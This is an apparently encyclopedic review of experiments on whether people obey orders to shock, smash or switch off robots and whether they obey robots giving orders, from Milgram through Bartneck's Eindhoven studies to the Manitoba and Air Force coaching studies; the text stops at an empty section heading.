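# Whether people will switch off or mistreat a robot when another robot tells them to

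## Orders, obedience and robots: the background

Research on obedience to robots covers how people respond to orders from a machine and to orders to harm one. It draws on the social psychology of obedience, which goes back to the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. It is also part of human-robot interaction, the study of how people behave around robots. Until recently, experimenters studied the two kinds of orders separately. In some experiments, a person ordered participants to hurt or destroy a robot. In others, a robot gave the orders, often for dull work and sometimes for acts that could harm another person.

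*I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off* (Wright, Dang and Sebo, 2025) directly tested what people do when one robot tells them to switch off another. In the study, a person stands at a table building towers of blocks with two small robots. One robot directs the task. The other fetches the blocks but does it badly, ramming a block into the tower and then driving in circles. The robot in charge tells the person to pick up the faulty robot and turn it off. A person who turns it off may be deferring to the robot in charge, or to the researchers who gave it that role, or may simply agree that the other robot is broken.

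### Three roles

Every experiment of this kind has someone who gives an order, a participant who carries it out or refuses, and a target who bears the consequences. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), a pooled analysis of Milgram's data, calls these roles experimenter, teacher and learner. The participant is always human, but a robot can take either of the other roles.

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, used a human experimenter and a robot learner. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used a robot experimenter and a human learner. Wright and colleagues used robots in both roles.

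| | Human target | Robot target |
|---|---|---|
| **Human gives the order** | Milgram: a scientist tells people to shock a man | Bartneck and Hu: an experimenter tells people to shock a robot |
| **Robot gives the order** | Grzyb and colleagues: a robot tells people to shock a person in the next room | Wright and colleagues: a robot tells people to switch off another robot |

Reading along a row shows what changes when the victim is a machine, and reading down a column shows what changes when the authority is one. The comparison is rough because the experimenters also changed the harm, the setting and the pressure to continue. The table has no cell for a large group of experiments in which a robot orders people to keep doing a tedious job, so only the person obeying suffers.

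In Milgram's experiments, as Haslam and colleagues point out, the experimenter and learner had no direct relationship, since everything between them passed through the teacher. In the bottom right-hand cell, however, two robots at one table can look like old teammates or like strangers, and a participant may take that into account before acting against one of them.

Compliance means doing what one is asked or told to do while free to refuse. *A Matter of Height* (2025), an experiment on whether a taller robot can get people to answer more survey questions, uses the word in this sense. Obedience is a kind of compliance in which a person follows an order, usually against their own wishes, from someone they believe has the right to give it. *When Humans Obey AI*, a preprint that develops a questionnaire on the subject, likewise ties obedience to seeing an AI system as a legitimate authority.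 Someone who is told to turn off a robot and does so because it is plainly malfunctioning has complied with the instruction, but this may not be obedience.

### Milgram's procedure

Milgram told his volunteers that they were helping with a study of punishment and memory. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the best-known version, the New Baseline. A rigged draw made the volunteer the teacher and an actor the learner. The experimenter, another actor, strapped the learner into a chair and took the teacher to a shock generator in the adjoining room. Its 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels from "slight shock" to "XXX". The teacher asked the learner memory questions and was supposed to give a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time.

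The learner received no shocks, and his reactions came from a tape. He had mentioned a mild heart condition at the start, and at 150 and 195 volts he complained that his heart was bothering him. At 300 volts he refused to cooperate, and from then on he screamed. After 345 volts he fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used scripted prods, starting with the mildest, "Please continue". The experimenter then said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that continuing was absolutely essential, and finally that the teacher had no other choice. With two special prods, the experimenter could also say that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage or that the learner's wishes made no difference. A session ended when the teacher refused for good or had given three shocks at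 450 volts. Milgram counted only teachers who gave all three of those shocks as obedient.

In the New Baseline, 65% of participants went to the maximum shock. That figure made the experiments famous, but it comes from one version among many. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. In the version Milgram called "Proximity", where the learner was in the same room as the teacher, 16 of 40 people (40%) did. When the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate, 12 of 40 (30%) did.

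Robot researchers compare their results with the 40% obedience rate in Milgram's "Proximity" condition. Bartneck and Hu copied that condition as closely as they could by sitting each participant at a table facing the robot. Comparing their result with the 65% who obeyed when the victim was out of sight would have confused the effect of having a machine as the victim with the effect of having the victim in view. Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland found that obedience rises when the experimenter is close and falls when the learner is close (Medical Xpress, *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 2024). When the robot giving orders and the robot victim are at the same table, both effects apply.

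Two less familiar versions of Milgram's experiment come closer to the situation of a robot in charge. In both, the experimenter left the room and an actor posing as a fellow volunteer chose the shock levels. When the experimenter had expressly given the actor that power, 11 of 20 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 4 of 20 when the actor merely suggested the levels. The groups were small, but the difference illustrates delegated authority, which someone has only because people think a person or an institution backs them. This may be the only kind of authority a robot in a university laboratory has.

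Work on robots gives this idea some support. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, University of Toronto researchers found that people trusted a robot's help more when it appeared as an assistant to a human authority than when it appeared to be in charge. Other experiments have found that people comply more with a robot of higher standing, and *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes the evidence on robot authority as mixed.

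Critics have long doubted whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants could safely assume Yale would not let anyone come to harm. Milgram answered that 80.1% of participants later said they had thought the shocks were fully or probably real. Later analysis of his archive gave the critics some support. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not.

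Robot experiments have their own form of this problem. Many use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. A participant who suspects that a person is in control is no longer responding to a robot's order. Orne and Holland's argument applies even when the deception works, because a laboratory that lets one robot tell a participant to switch off another can presumably switch it back on.

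### Why people obey, and what a robot would change

Milgram explained obedience as the result of an "agentic state", in which a person under authority acts as an instrument of someone else's will and stops feeling fully responsible. Some later laboratory work fits this explanation. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, reports that people who gave real, mildly painful shocks under orders had a weaker sense of agency and responsibility, and less empathy for the victim's pain, than people who chose freely. Of about 800 volunteers in Caspar's experiments, 27 disobeyed.

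When Milgram's obedient participants were asked afterwards to divide up responsibility, they gave the experimenter only slightly more than themselves, which is not what the theory predicts. The prods also fit the theory poorly. The first three are closer to requests than commands, and they generally worked, while participants always refused the one outright command. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram on both counts. They argue that people who have just hurt someone may well reproach themselves, and that a polite request from a professor can work as an order. The last prod also broke a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. These replies are reasonable, but if requests count as orders, it is harder to say what result would refute the theory.

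Under the agentic account, a participant who cannot blame a small machine on a table might still pass responsibility to the people who built it and gave it the job. The account therefore predicts that people will obey a robot much more when an institution visibly backs it.

In a rival account, "engaged followership", participants obey or refuse depending on whether they identify more strongly with the research or with the learner. According to *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Milgram's participants knew the learner was suffering but carried on because they identified with his scientific project. Grzyb and Dolinski think the evidence for this is weak, and cite an experiment in which obedience stayed just as high when a purely commercial marketing test replaced the supposed memory study.

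Recordings of Milgram's sessions also cast doubt on the idea that participants obeyed because they were committed to the experiment. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of 136 recordings by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. Each shock belonged to a five-step routine of question, evaluation, announcement, shock and correct answer. Obedient participants broke the routine in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question over the learner's screams. Participants who eventually quit had broken it in 30.6% of their sequences up to that point. People who cared about a memory experiment would be expected to follow its routine more closely than the obedient participants did. However, the recordings cannot show motives, and a committed participant might also have broken the routine in a panic.

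If engaged followership is right, it should matter little whether a professor or a robot speaks for the project, as long as the participant believes in the project. The target of the order matters more, because someone who has come to see both robots as teammates has a reason to refuse an order against one of them, whoever gives it.

Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler offer the remaining explanation, arguing that many participants continued because they dreaded an open clash with the experimenter. Milgram had noticed that people feared seeming arrogant and rude if they broke off. Grzyb and Dolinski report Künstler's comparison of Milgram's versions of the experiment. Completion averaged 11.25% where participants could stop without a confrontation and 54.61% where stopping required one. The gap is large, but Milgram did not design his versions for this comparison, and they differed in other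 ways. For instance, when he let teachers choose the shock level themselves, 1 of 40 went to the top. Nobody was ordering them to, so fear of confrontation isn't needed to explain why the other 39 held back.

On this account, a robot's power to get people to obey depends on whether refusing it feels rude. If ignoring a robot feels no ruder than ignoring a car's seat-belt chime, compliance should be close to Künstler's lower figure. A human experimenter in the room would confound the test, because refusing the robot would also mean refusing the experimenter.

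An experimenter could separate the three accounts by using the same robot throughout and varying who backs it, what the work is for, or how awkward it is to refuse. Grzyb and colleagues replaced a professor with a robot in a university study. This change does not rule out any of the three accounts, because the institution and the scientific purpose stayed the same.

### The media equation

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the media equation in 1996. It is the hypothesis that people apply the same social rules to computers and robots as to other people, so they might feel rude when they refuse a robot. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) tested a similar idea in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, in which participants were told to give shocks to a computer-generated learner. All of them knew she was not real. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 12 said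 they had wanted to stop, compared with 1 of the 11 who dealt with her almost entirely through text. The 23 also showed more physical signs of stress, and two of them emphasized the right answers while reading aloud, to help her. Yet 17 of the 23 gave her every shock. People can evidently feel for a target they know is artificial and still follow instructions to harm it.

Bartneck and Hu saw a limit to the hypothesis in everyday life, where owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, switched it off when it bored them, though nobody would accept that treatment of a real dog. The hypothesis also makes conflicting predictions when one robot orders a person to act against another. If people treat the robot in charge as they would a human boss, they should tend to obey it, but if they treat the target robot as they would a human colleague, they should hesitate to act against it. A refusal might therefore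 mean that the participant took the target seriously or that they did not take the boss seriously.

### Damage, switching off and taking over the work

The act being ordered also matters. Some orders call for permanent damage, as when Bartneck and Hu handed participants a hammer and told them to kill a small crawling robot. Switching a robot off is normally routine and reversible, but experimenters can make it more serious by adding a lasting loss. In an experiment described by IEEE Spectrum, participants were told that the switch would permanently erase the robot's memory and personality. The robot's behavior as it is switched off may also matter. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) examined whether people read social meaning into a robotic arm's gestures when they turn it off.

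In the 2025 experiment, the robot in charge first told participants to fetch a block that the other robot should have brought, and only at the end told them to switch that robot off. Taking over a robot's work leaves the machine running, and is a slight only to someone who thinks the robot has a job of its own. Some participants may have felt that switching the robot off harmed it, and others that they were putting away a faulty tool. The percentage who switched it off therefore does not measure the same thing as the percentage who gave 450 volts.

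## 2005 to 2008: people told by a person to shock, smash or switch off a robot

Between 2005 and 2008, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues at the Technical University of Eindhoven in the Netherlands published three experiments in which a person ordered participants to harm a robot. They wanted to find out where the media equation stops holding. They reasoned that ordinary use of robots would not reveal this, so they chose acts that most people would find very hard to commit against another person. Most of the participants were students or staff at the university, and each received five euros.

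### Electric shocks

In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) put a robot in the place of the learner in Milgram's experiment. Twenty people took part, one at a time. The robot could show emotions on its face and shake its arms, and cables connected it to a console where the participant set the voltage. The experimenter told participants that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Each participant had to teach it 20 word combinations, giving a shock after every mistake and adding 15 volts each time. The experimenter added that the shocks had to continue even if the robot refused to go on.

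As the voltage rose, the robot moved more violently and spoke in a synthesized voice from a script based on Milgram's. It asked the participant to stop, complained that its circuits could not handle the voltage and refused to carry on. The experimenter stayed in the room and, if participants wanted to quit, urged them up to three times to continue. All 20 participants went to 450 volts. Bartneck and colleagues write that participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the urging was always enough to keep them going. They do not say how many needed urging, so it is unclear whether most people struggled or only one or two.

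The Eindhoven study had no human learner, so the statistical test compares the 20 people who shocked the robot with the 40 in Milgram's "Proximity" condition. The average final shock was 450 volts for the robot and 315 volts for the man, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups differed in much more than the learner. Milgram ran his sessions in the early 1960s with members of the American public, while the Eindhoven group studied or worked at a Dutch technical university more than forty years later. Some of them may have heard of Milgram. They also had a technical reason for the shocks, and the warning about refusals may have made the robot's pleas sound like part of the test.

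A present-day human group might not have behaved like Milgram's participants. In the Polish experiment on physical distance, 57 of 80 participants followed every instruction when the learner was in the room with them, according to Medical Xpress, and 70 of 80 did so when the learner was elsewhere. These figures do not transfer directly because the researchers stopped each session at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and some of the 57 might have quit later. Half of the 80 also had the experimenter in another room. The early stop suggests a better design, in which experimenters could randomly assign people to a human or a robot learner and end both versions at 150 volts.

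Bartneck and Hu, who published the experiment again in 2008, concede that there may have been a ceiling effect. When everyone reaches the top of a scale, it can't measure how much further they would have gone. It also gives the same score to someone who pressed every switch cheerfully and someone who gave in only after being urged three times. And 20 people are too few to show that nobody would refuse. If one person in ten would refuse, a group of 20 would still contain no refusers about 12% of the time.

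In *Cruelty towards robots*, Rosalia, Menges and colleagues (2005) concluded from the same experiment that the media equation applies to robots only to a certain degree. Bartneck and Hu thought this could mean either that the hypothesis does not cover abuse or that a robot is a social actor in a different sense from a computer. Another possible explanation is that participants did not believe electricity could hurt a robot, but the researchers did not ask them about this.

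### A hammer and a small crawling robot

To avoid the ceiling effect, the group moved to a more severe act, telling people to destroy a robot with a hammer. *Killing a robot* (Bartneck, 2006) described a plan for 40 participants. *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007) reported that 25 industrial design students took part, 15 men and 10 women, because each session used up a robot and the group could not afford more.

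The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a cheap device that moves towards light. In the "smart" version, both light sensors worked at full sensitivity, so the robot followed a flashlight easily. In the "stupid" version, the researchers turned one sensor down to its minimum, and the robot had trouble finding the light. They first tried a smaller difference, but 16 students in a pre-test could not tell the two versions apart and, if anything, rated the stupid one slightly more intelligent.

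The experimenter told each student that the study was testing genetic algorithms, programs that improve over generations as the most successful individuals pass on their features. The student would help with the selection by playing with a robot. Cameras would track the robot, and a laptop would analyze its behavior and report the result. After three minutes the laptop sounded an alarm and always showed that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said to kill the robot immediately, before it could pass on its genes.

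If a student hesitated or asked questions, the experimenter said that killing the robot was absolutely necessary for the study, which is close to Milgram's third prod. The experimenter repeated the instruction until the robot had stopped moving and its lights were off, when it counted as dead. The session would end if a student refused three times in a row. Bartneck and colleagues don't mention anyone who did, and they graded the damage to all 25 robots, from scratches to almost complete destruction.

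The laptop had already rated the robot a failure before any person gave an order. It gave no orders itself, but its verdict was the reason for the order, and the students had no way to check it. Fourteen of them had just played with a robot that followed the light well, and they got the same verdict as everyone else. One student remarked afterwards, "I like it, although its actions are not perfect." Bartneck originally planned for the experimenter to announce the computer's finding. Neither the plan nor the experiment included a group that got the order without the verdict, so the data cannot show how much the verdict mattered.

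Students hit the stupid robot 9.6 times on average and the smart one 3.4 times, but the counts varied widely between students, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .045). The number of hits is also hard to interpret. A student who felt sorry for the robot might kill it with one hard blow out of mercy, or might tap it several times to do as little damage as possible. The videos showed both behaviors. Robots that took more hits did not break into more pieces, and the smart and stupid robots were damaged about equally.

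Women rated the robots as more intelligent than men did, yet hit them more often, an average of 8.1 times against 4.8. If seeming intelligent protected a robot, the women would be expected to hit less. The difference was not statistically significant, and Bartneck and Hu suspect that the women had less practice with hammers. Bartneck and colleagues also acknowledge that students who held back may have been thinking about money, since a robot that works well looks more expensive.

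A camera fault ruined two measures that would have been better evidence: how long each student waited before the first blow and how often the experimenter had to repeat the order. In 2007 Bartneck and colleagues wrote that the camera had recorded no audio. Bartneck and Hu later put the loss at two thirds of the participants and called it embarrassing that such a simple problem had compromised the study.

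The remaining evidence is a few remarks and the students' visible behavior. One student called the robot innocent, and another called the procedure inhumane. Almost all the students giggled or laughed during the killing. Bartneck and Hu compare this with the nervous laughter of one of Milgram's participants and take it as a sign that the students believed in the setup. That may be right, but the students may also have laughed because they found it funny to be told to kill a toy with a hammer.

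### Switching off the iCat

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people switch a robot off instead of hitting it with a hammer, and this time they managed to record people's hesitation. The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut disconnects it.

Participants read on an instruction sheet that they would help develop a robot's personality by playing a game with it, and that they would then have to switch it off, which would erase its memory and personality forever. Each of them then spent eight minutes alone with the iCat, a 38-centimeter robot with a movable cat-like face. They played Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden sequence of colors, with the robot as their partner. The robot gave some participants good suggestions and others poor ones. The agreeable version of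 the robot asked politely whether it could make a suggestion, and the other version insisted that it was its turn. An experimenter in another room controlled everything the robot did.

When the game was over, the experimenter told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The robot immediately began to plead, asking, "You are not going to switch me off are you?" To switch it off, the participant had to turn a dial through 300 degrees, and the robot's speech slowed down as the dial turned. Turning the dial back restored the voice, so participants could change their minds partway through.

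All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. Bartneck and colleagues defined hesitation time as the time from the instruction until the dial reached the off position. The averages were as follows.

| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Good suggestions** | 34.5 seconds (8 people) | 15.3 seconds (8 people) |
| **Poor suggestions** | 17.7 seconds (11 people) | 11.8 seconds (11 people) |

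Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of this time passed before the turn or between attempts. Both the quality of the suggestions (p = .048) and the robot's manners (p = .015) made a statistically significant difference. The interaction between them was not significant, so there is no firm evidence that being helpful and polite together adds more than the two effects separately, even though that combination stands out in the table.

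The groups were very small. The group that hesitated longest had eight people and a standard deviation of 23 seconds, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care. They started with 49 people but excluded seven because a software error repeatedly gave them the same puzzle. They excluded four more because of irregularities in the procedure, including one man who switched the robot off before anyone told him to.

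Press accounts have made the experiment sound more like Milgram's than it was. GBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) describes a scientist, modeled on Milgram's authority figure, who made it clear that the participant had to turn the robot off. In the experiment, the person giving the order was in another room. Bartneck and colleagues state that nobody forced the participants or urged them further, and that they could have left the robot on. The broadcast also reports that people hesitated for about 35 seconds with a helpful robot, but that figure is for the robot that was both helpful and agreeable. With the agreeable and less agreeable versions combined, people hesitated for about 25 seconds with the helpful robot.

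Milgram's experimenter had to press many participants to go on, and Haslam and colleagues found that Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter was out of the room. In Eindhoven, one instruction over a radio was enough for everyone, with no further prods. This suggests that the Eindhoven participants' resistance was weak, even though some talked and apologized to the robot while they put off turning the dial. However, they may not have felt entirely free to refuse, because the instruction sheet had said they would have to switch the robot off.

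### What a person's order could do

By 2008, Bartneck's group had analyzed the behavior of 83 people whom an experimenter had told to shock, smash or erase a robot, and had reported none who kept refusing to the end. The natural conclusion was that a person's order is enough to make people harm a robot, at least at a technical university, and that they often feel bad about doing it.

These experiments don't show whether people needed the order, because none had a group that could choose what to do with the robot without an instruction. Some people might gladly hit a toy robot with a hammer if given the chance. The experimenter was also in a stronger position than Milgram's had been, because a laboratory owns its robots, unlike a human learner, and is normally entitled to have them broken or wiped. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, later interviewed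 65 people in Glasgow whom they had told to hit a child-sized humanoid robot called Pepper. One of them explained why they had agreed by saying "it's your experiment, it's your robot, sure." Someone who reasons this way is following an order but also respecting the owner's wishes.

### What hesitation measures

When everyone complies, the compliance rate is the same for every robot, so hesitation time became an attractive measure of whether people treat one robot differently from another. Bartneck and colleagues also interpreted hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive to some degree.

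The argument starts from reciprocity. People hesitated longer to switch off a robot that had helped them, as if they owed it something. But sparing the robot repays that debt only if being switched off is bad for it, which requires the robot to be in some way alive. The design gives this some support. All four groups heard the same order and used the same dial, but the robot's behavior during the game differed between groups, so its behavior probably caused the differences in hesitation, whatever people were thinking.

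Returning a robot's favor is weaker evidence that people see it as alive. Clifford Nass, who co-developed the media equation, found that people did more of a boring color-matching task for a computer that had helped them than for another computer across the room. The helpful computer had no face or voice, and it is hard to believe anyone thought it was alive. People can evidently return a favor to a machine out of habit. They may also hesitate to switch off a good Mastermind partner because they dislike wasting something useful.

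The same group soon found evidence against its own interpretation. In *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), 62 people in Kyoto played Mastermind with either the iCat or Robovie II, a taller robot with arms. An alarm clock replaced the walkie-talkie as the signal to switch the robot off. Afterwards the participants rated how alive and how intelligent the robot had seemed. The two ratings were correlated (r = .56), but neither correlated significantly with how long participants hesitated before switching the robot off.

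This doesn't settle the question, because both robots in Kyoto gave equally good advice. Their behavior varied less, which left less variation in hesitation for the ratings to explain. Still, this was the direct test of the idea, and the result was negative. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2007), in *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot's Embodiment*, had already drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same data, suggesting that a robot's behavior matters more than its body for how alive it seems. In 2008, Bartneck and Hu presented the idea that people saw the robots as "sort of alive" only as speculation.

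Riddoch and Cross simply asked people why they had hesitated to hit a robot. Participants first spent about ten minutes with Pepper, which performed small routines and chatted about a shopping list. The experimenter then produced a metal mallet, said that the robot was specially built to break safely, and asked them to hit it once, hard, on the head. The experimenter stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it. Hesitation was measured only until the person began to stand, so the times are not comparable with those from Eindhoven.

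People gave several reasons for hesitating. Thirty of the 65 said they had needed time to take in the sudden change of task, 25 had worried about the cost, and 18 had been distracted by the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Seven had been working out how to do the most damage. But 33 people also spoke of the robot as a social presence or as something with a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, and 16 described a connection with it. Seeing the robot as a social being clearly contributed to many people's hesitation, but timing the pause can't separate this from worry about the cost, so a long pause by itself is weak evidence that a robot seems alive.

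A short pause doesn't necessarily mean indifference either. Most participants stood up within 25 seconds and few protested more than once, but 37 told the interviewer that they had not wanted to hit Pepper and had agreed because they thought the experiment required it. One said they would have flatly refused if a friend had asked them to do the same thing at home with their own robot.

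## 2008 to 2025: robots that order people to do dull or odd work

The people in Glasgow who agreed to hit Pepper were responding to a human researcher. When a robot gives the instructions instead, participants are still in a laboratory run by people, so they might obey for either of two reasons. The robot may have some authority of its own, even if weak, in which case people should be more likely to obey a more imposing or human-like robot. Or its authority may come only from the researchers.

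### A request to throw away textbooks

Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, had people move books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video screen. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it either way. When it made the odd request that they throw new textbooks in the trash, they were more likely to comply if it was in the room. They also kept a greater distance from it there. Some participants in the video condition may have doubted that the robot meant the trash can, because gestures are harder to read on a flat screen, but the difference remained when the researchers added depth information to make the gestures clearer.

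The laboratory and the request were the same in both versions, so delegated authority alone doesn't explain the difference. A robot in the room may be harder to ignore. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen.

It is less clear whether anyone obeyed against their wishes. Bainbridge and colleagues were studying trust, among other things, and participants may have assumed there was a good reason for the request or that someone would take the books out again.

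Embarrassing orders are a better test of whether people will do something they dislike. In 2019, Schneeberger and colleagues had either an animated character or a human on a video call give people up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% completed all 18, and people obeyed the character as much as the human. But the human was also on a screen, which may have removed some of the advantage of being in the room.

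### Renaming files for 80 minutes

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), a study at the University of Manitoba in Canada, adapted Milgram's experiment so that the worst thing participants faced was boredom. The researchers said they were collecting examples for machine-learning systems and wanted as much data as each person would give. Participants renamed image files by hand, changing .jpg to .png. The first batch had 10 files, and later ones had 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. Participants did not know how many batches there would be. At five seconds a file, the last batch alone would have taken almost seven hours, but the researchers ended the session after 80 minutes.

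An experimenter called Jim supervised from another desk. For about half the participants, Jim was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, Jim was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice. A hidden operator controlled the robot from the next room, choosing from prepared replies or improvising new ones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers warned participants that the robot needed time to think, and a light on its chest blinked while the operator worked out what to say.

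World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), an article by two of the researchers, lists the four prods, which they modeled on Milgram's. When a participant tried to quit, Jim first said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, Jim said there was not enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. Anyone who still refused could stop. If a participant resumed work and later tried to quit again, Jim restarted from the mildest prod.

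With the human Jim, 12 of 14 participants (86%) kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 6 of 13 (46%) with the robot. Because the groups were small, the true rate for the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 71%, and the difference between the human and the robot is only just statistically significant.

The cover story also complicates the comparison. To explain why a robot was running the session, the researchers said they were helping the engineering department test its artificial intelligence. Participants may have stayed longer because they wanted to help with that test, or they may have taken the robot less seriously because it was a prototype, and neither reason applied to the man in the lab coat.

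The group then varied the robot in Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young's *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*. Some participants worked under a Nao that seemed autonomous, and others under one that seemed to have a remote operator. Others worked under a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, or a computer server with lights and sounds. Of the 32 participants, 44% worked to the end.

*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) combines the results: 86% for the human, 46% for the Nao, 38% for the disc and 50% for the server. The figures for the human and the Nao are the same as in 2013, so they probably come from the same sessions and don't count as a second test.

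If a robot's authority came from its body, people should obey a humanoid robot more than a computer server. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy on obedience, but 32 participants spread over several versions of the experiment are too few to reveal a moderate effect. In groups of eight, the gap between 38% and 50% would be a single person. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. Obeying could also lead people to describe the robot as an authority, since that would justify having spent 80 minutes renaming files for it.

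### Arguing with the robot

Participants argued with the Nao, offered compromises and tried to reason with it. The researchers had told them twice aloud and once in writing that they were free to leave, and many pointed this out but then went on working. CTV News describes a video in which the robot announces the batch of 5,000 files and a participant replies, "Pass. Next task." Participants protested sooner and more often with the robot than with the human.

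The hidden operator could answer people's points, so they were arguing with a person, even if they didn't know it. Their arguing therefore doesn't clearly show that they saw the robot as an authority in its own right, though there is little point in bargaining with something that cannot decide anything.

Some participants said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, yet they had carried on. People seem unlikely to respect the authority of a machine they think is malfunctioning, so these participants may have carried on because they expected the researchers to step in if something was wrong, or because they worried that leaving would spoil the study. In a passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, Cormier and colleagues say that people may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person. Their remark is some of the most direct evidence for delegated authority in the Manitoba work,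 but it is tentative and concerns only some participants.

The researchers had told everyone that they could stop whenever they liked, which seems to count against delegation. Participants who were deferring to the researchers had permission to leave, even when the robot told them to continue. However, they may have taken the robot's prods as a more recent statement of what the researchers wanted, and the human Jim contradicted the same promise and got more obedience.

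### Extra practice for a coach

The Manitoba researchers counted how many participants lasted 80 minutes. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) instead measured how much extra work a coach could get from people who thought they had done enough. They described the coach's authority as delegated from the start, because the experimenter introduced the coach as someone who would help and then left the room.

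Participants searched blurry radar images for four types of hostile vehicle. The researchers told them to practice until they felt ready for a test that required 850 points to pass, but there was no test. After every 25 images, participants saw a made-up score that was always slightly above the pass mark.

The first four times a participant pressed the button to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practicing. The first prompt was "Please continue with practice." By the fourth, the coach was saying that the participant's performance was sufficient but that more practice was absolutely essential. The fifth press ended the session. Haring and colleagues measured compliance as the time between the first and fifth presses. Two people, both with a robot coach, scored zero because they pressed the button five times in a row.

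The first experiment tested 60 civilians recruited on a university campus, and the second tested 91 US Air Force Academy cadets. Their average compliance times were as follows.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 21.5 minutes (20 people) | 27.6 minutes (20 people) |
| **Nao** | 9.6 minutes (20 people) | 8.8 minutes (23 people) |
| **Modified Roomba** | 9.8 minutes (20 people) | 11.4 minutes (27 people) |
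| **Baxter** | not used | 7.8 minutes (21 people) |

The human coach got participants to do at least twice as much extra work as any robot did. The differences between the robots were not statistically significant, although the robots looked very different. On a 100-point scale of human-likeness, the Nao scores about 46 and the modified Roomba less than 1. Haring and colleagues had expected Baxter, a humanoid industrial robot that stood about six feet tall in the experiment, to get more compliance because of its size. The groups in this experiment were larger than Manitoba's, so the results are better evidence that a robot's body makes little difference to compliance.

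The half of the civilians who saw their coach on live video complied for 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 15.6 minutes for those with a coach in the room. The textbook experiment found a difference in the same direction, but these averages include people who had a human coach, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = .054).

Cadets are trained to follow orders, yet they gave the robots about as much extra time as the civilians did. The cadets' human coach was in her fourth year and most of the participants were in their first, so she outranked them, while the robots had no rank. The cadets worked about six minutes longer for her than the civilians did for their human coach. Haring and colleagues didn't test this difference, and the two coaches were different people, but it is what one would expect if military obedience follows the chain of command and robots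 have no place in it.

The group had published part of the cadet data in 2019, and in that account the experimenter also acted as the human coach. If so, cadets with a human coach dealt directly with the person in charge, while the others dealt with a robot the experimenter had left behind. Some of the human's advantage may therefore come from being in charge rather than from being human.

The table can't show whether the robot's prompts account for about ten minutes of work, because no group practiced without a coach and people may have had their own reasons to go on. In early trials without the invented scores, 20 people practiced for an average of 92 minutes, much longer than people later did with any coach. Most didn't get through all four prompts, and some never asked to move on, because they felt they weren't good enough yet. The coach's second prompt, "Your performance could be improved,"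 may have worked by reviving those doubts, in which case people were taking advice rather than obeying an order.

Haring and colleagues also left out seven civilians who hadn't finished within the hour. They may have been the most persistent people, so the true averages could be higher, perhaps especially with the human coach.

Several participants complained that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn, and Haring and colleagues think this may have weakened the robots' delegated authority. But the human coach gave the same scripted feedback and ignored the same questions, and people kept working for her. They may have put up with poor coaching from a person because it would have been rude not to.

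### A smaller gap in Poland

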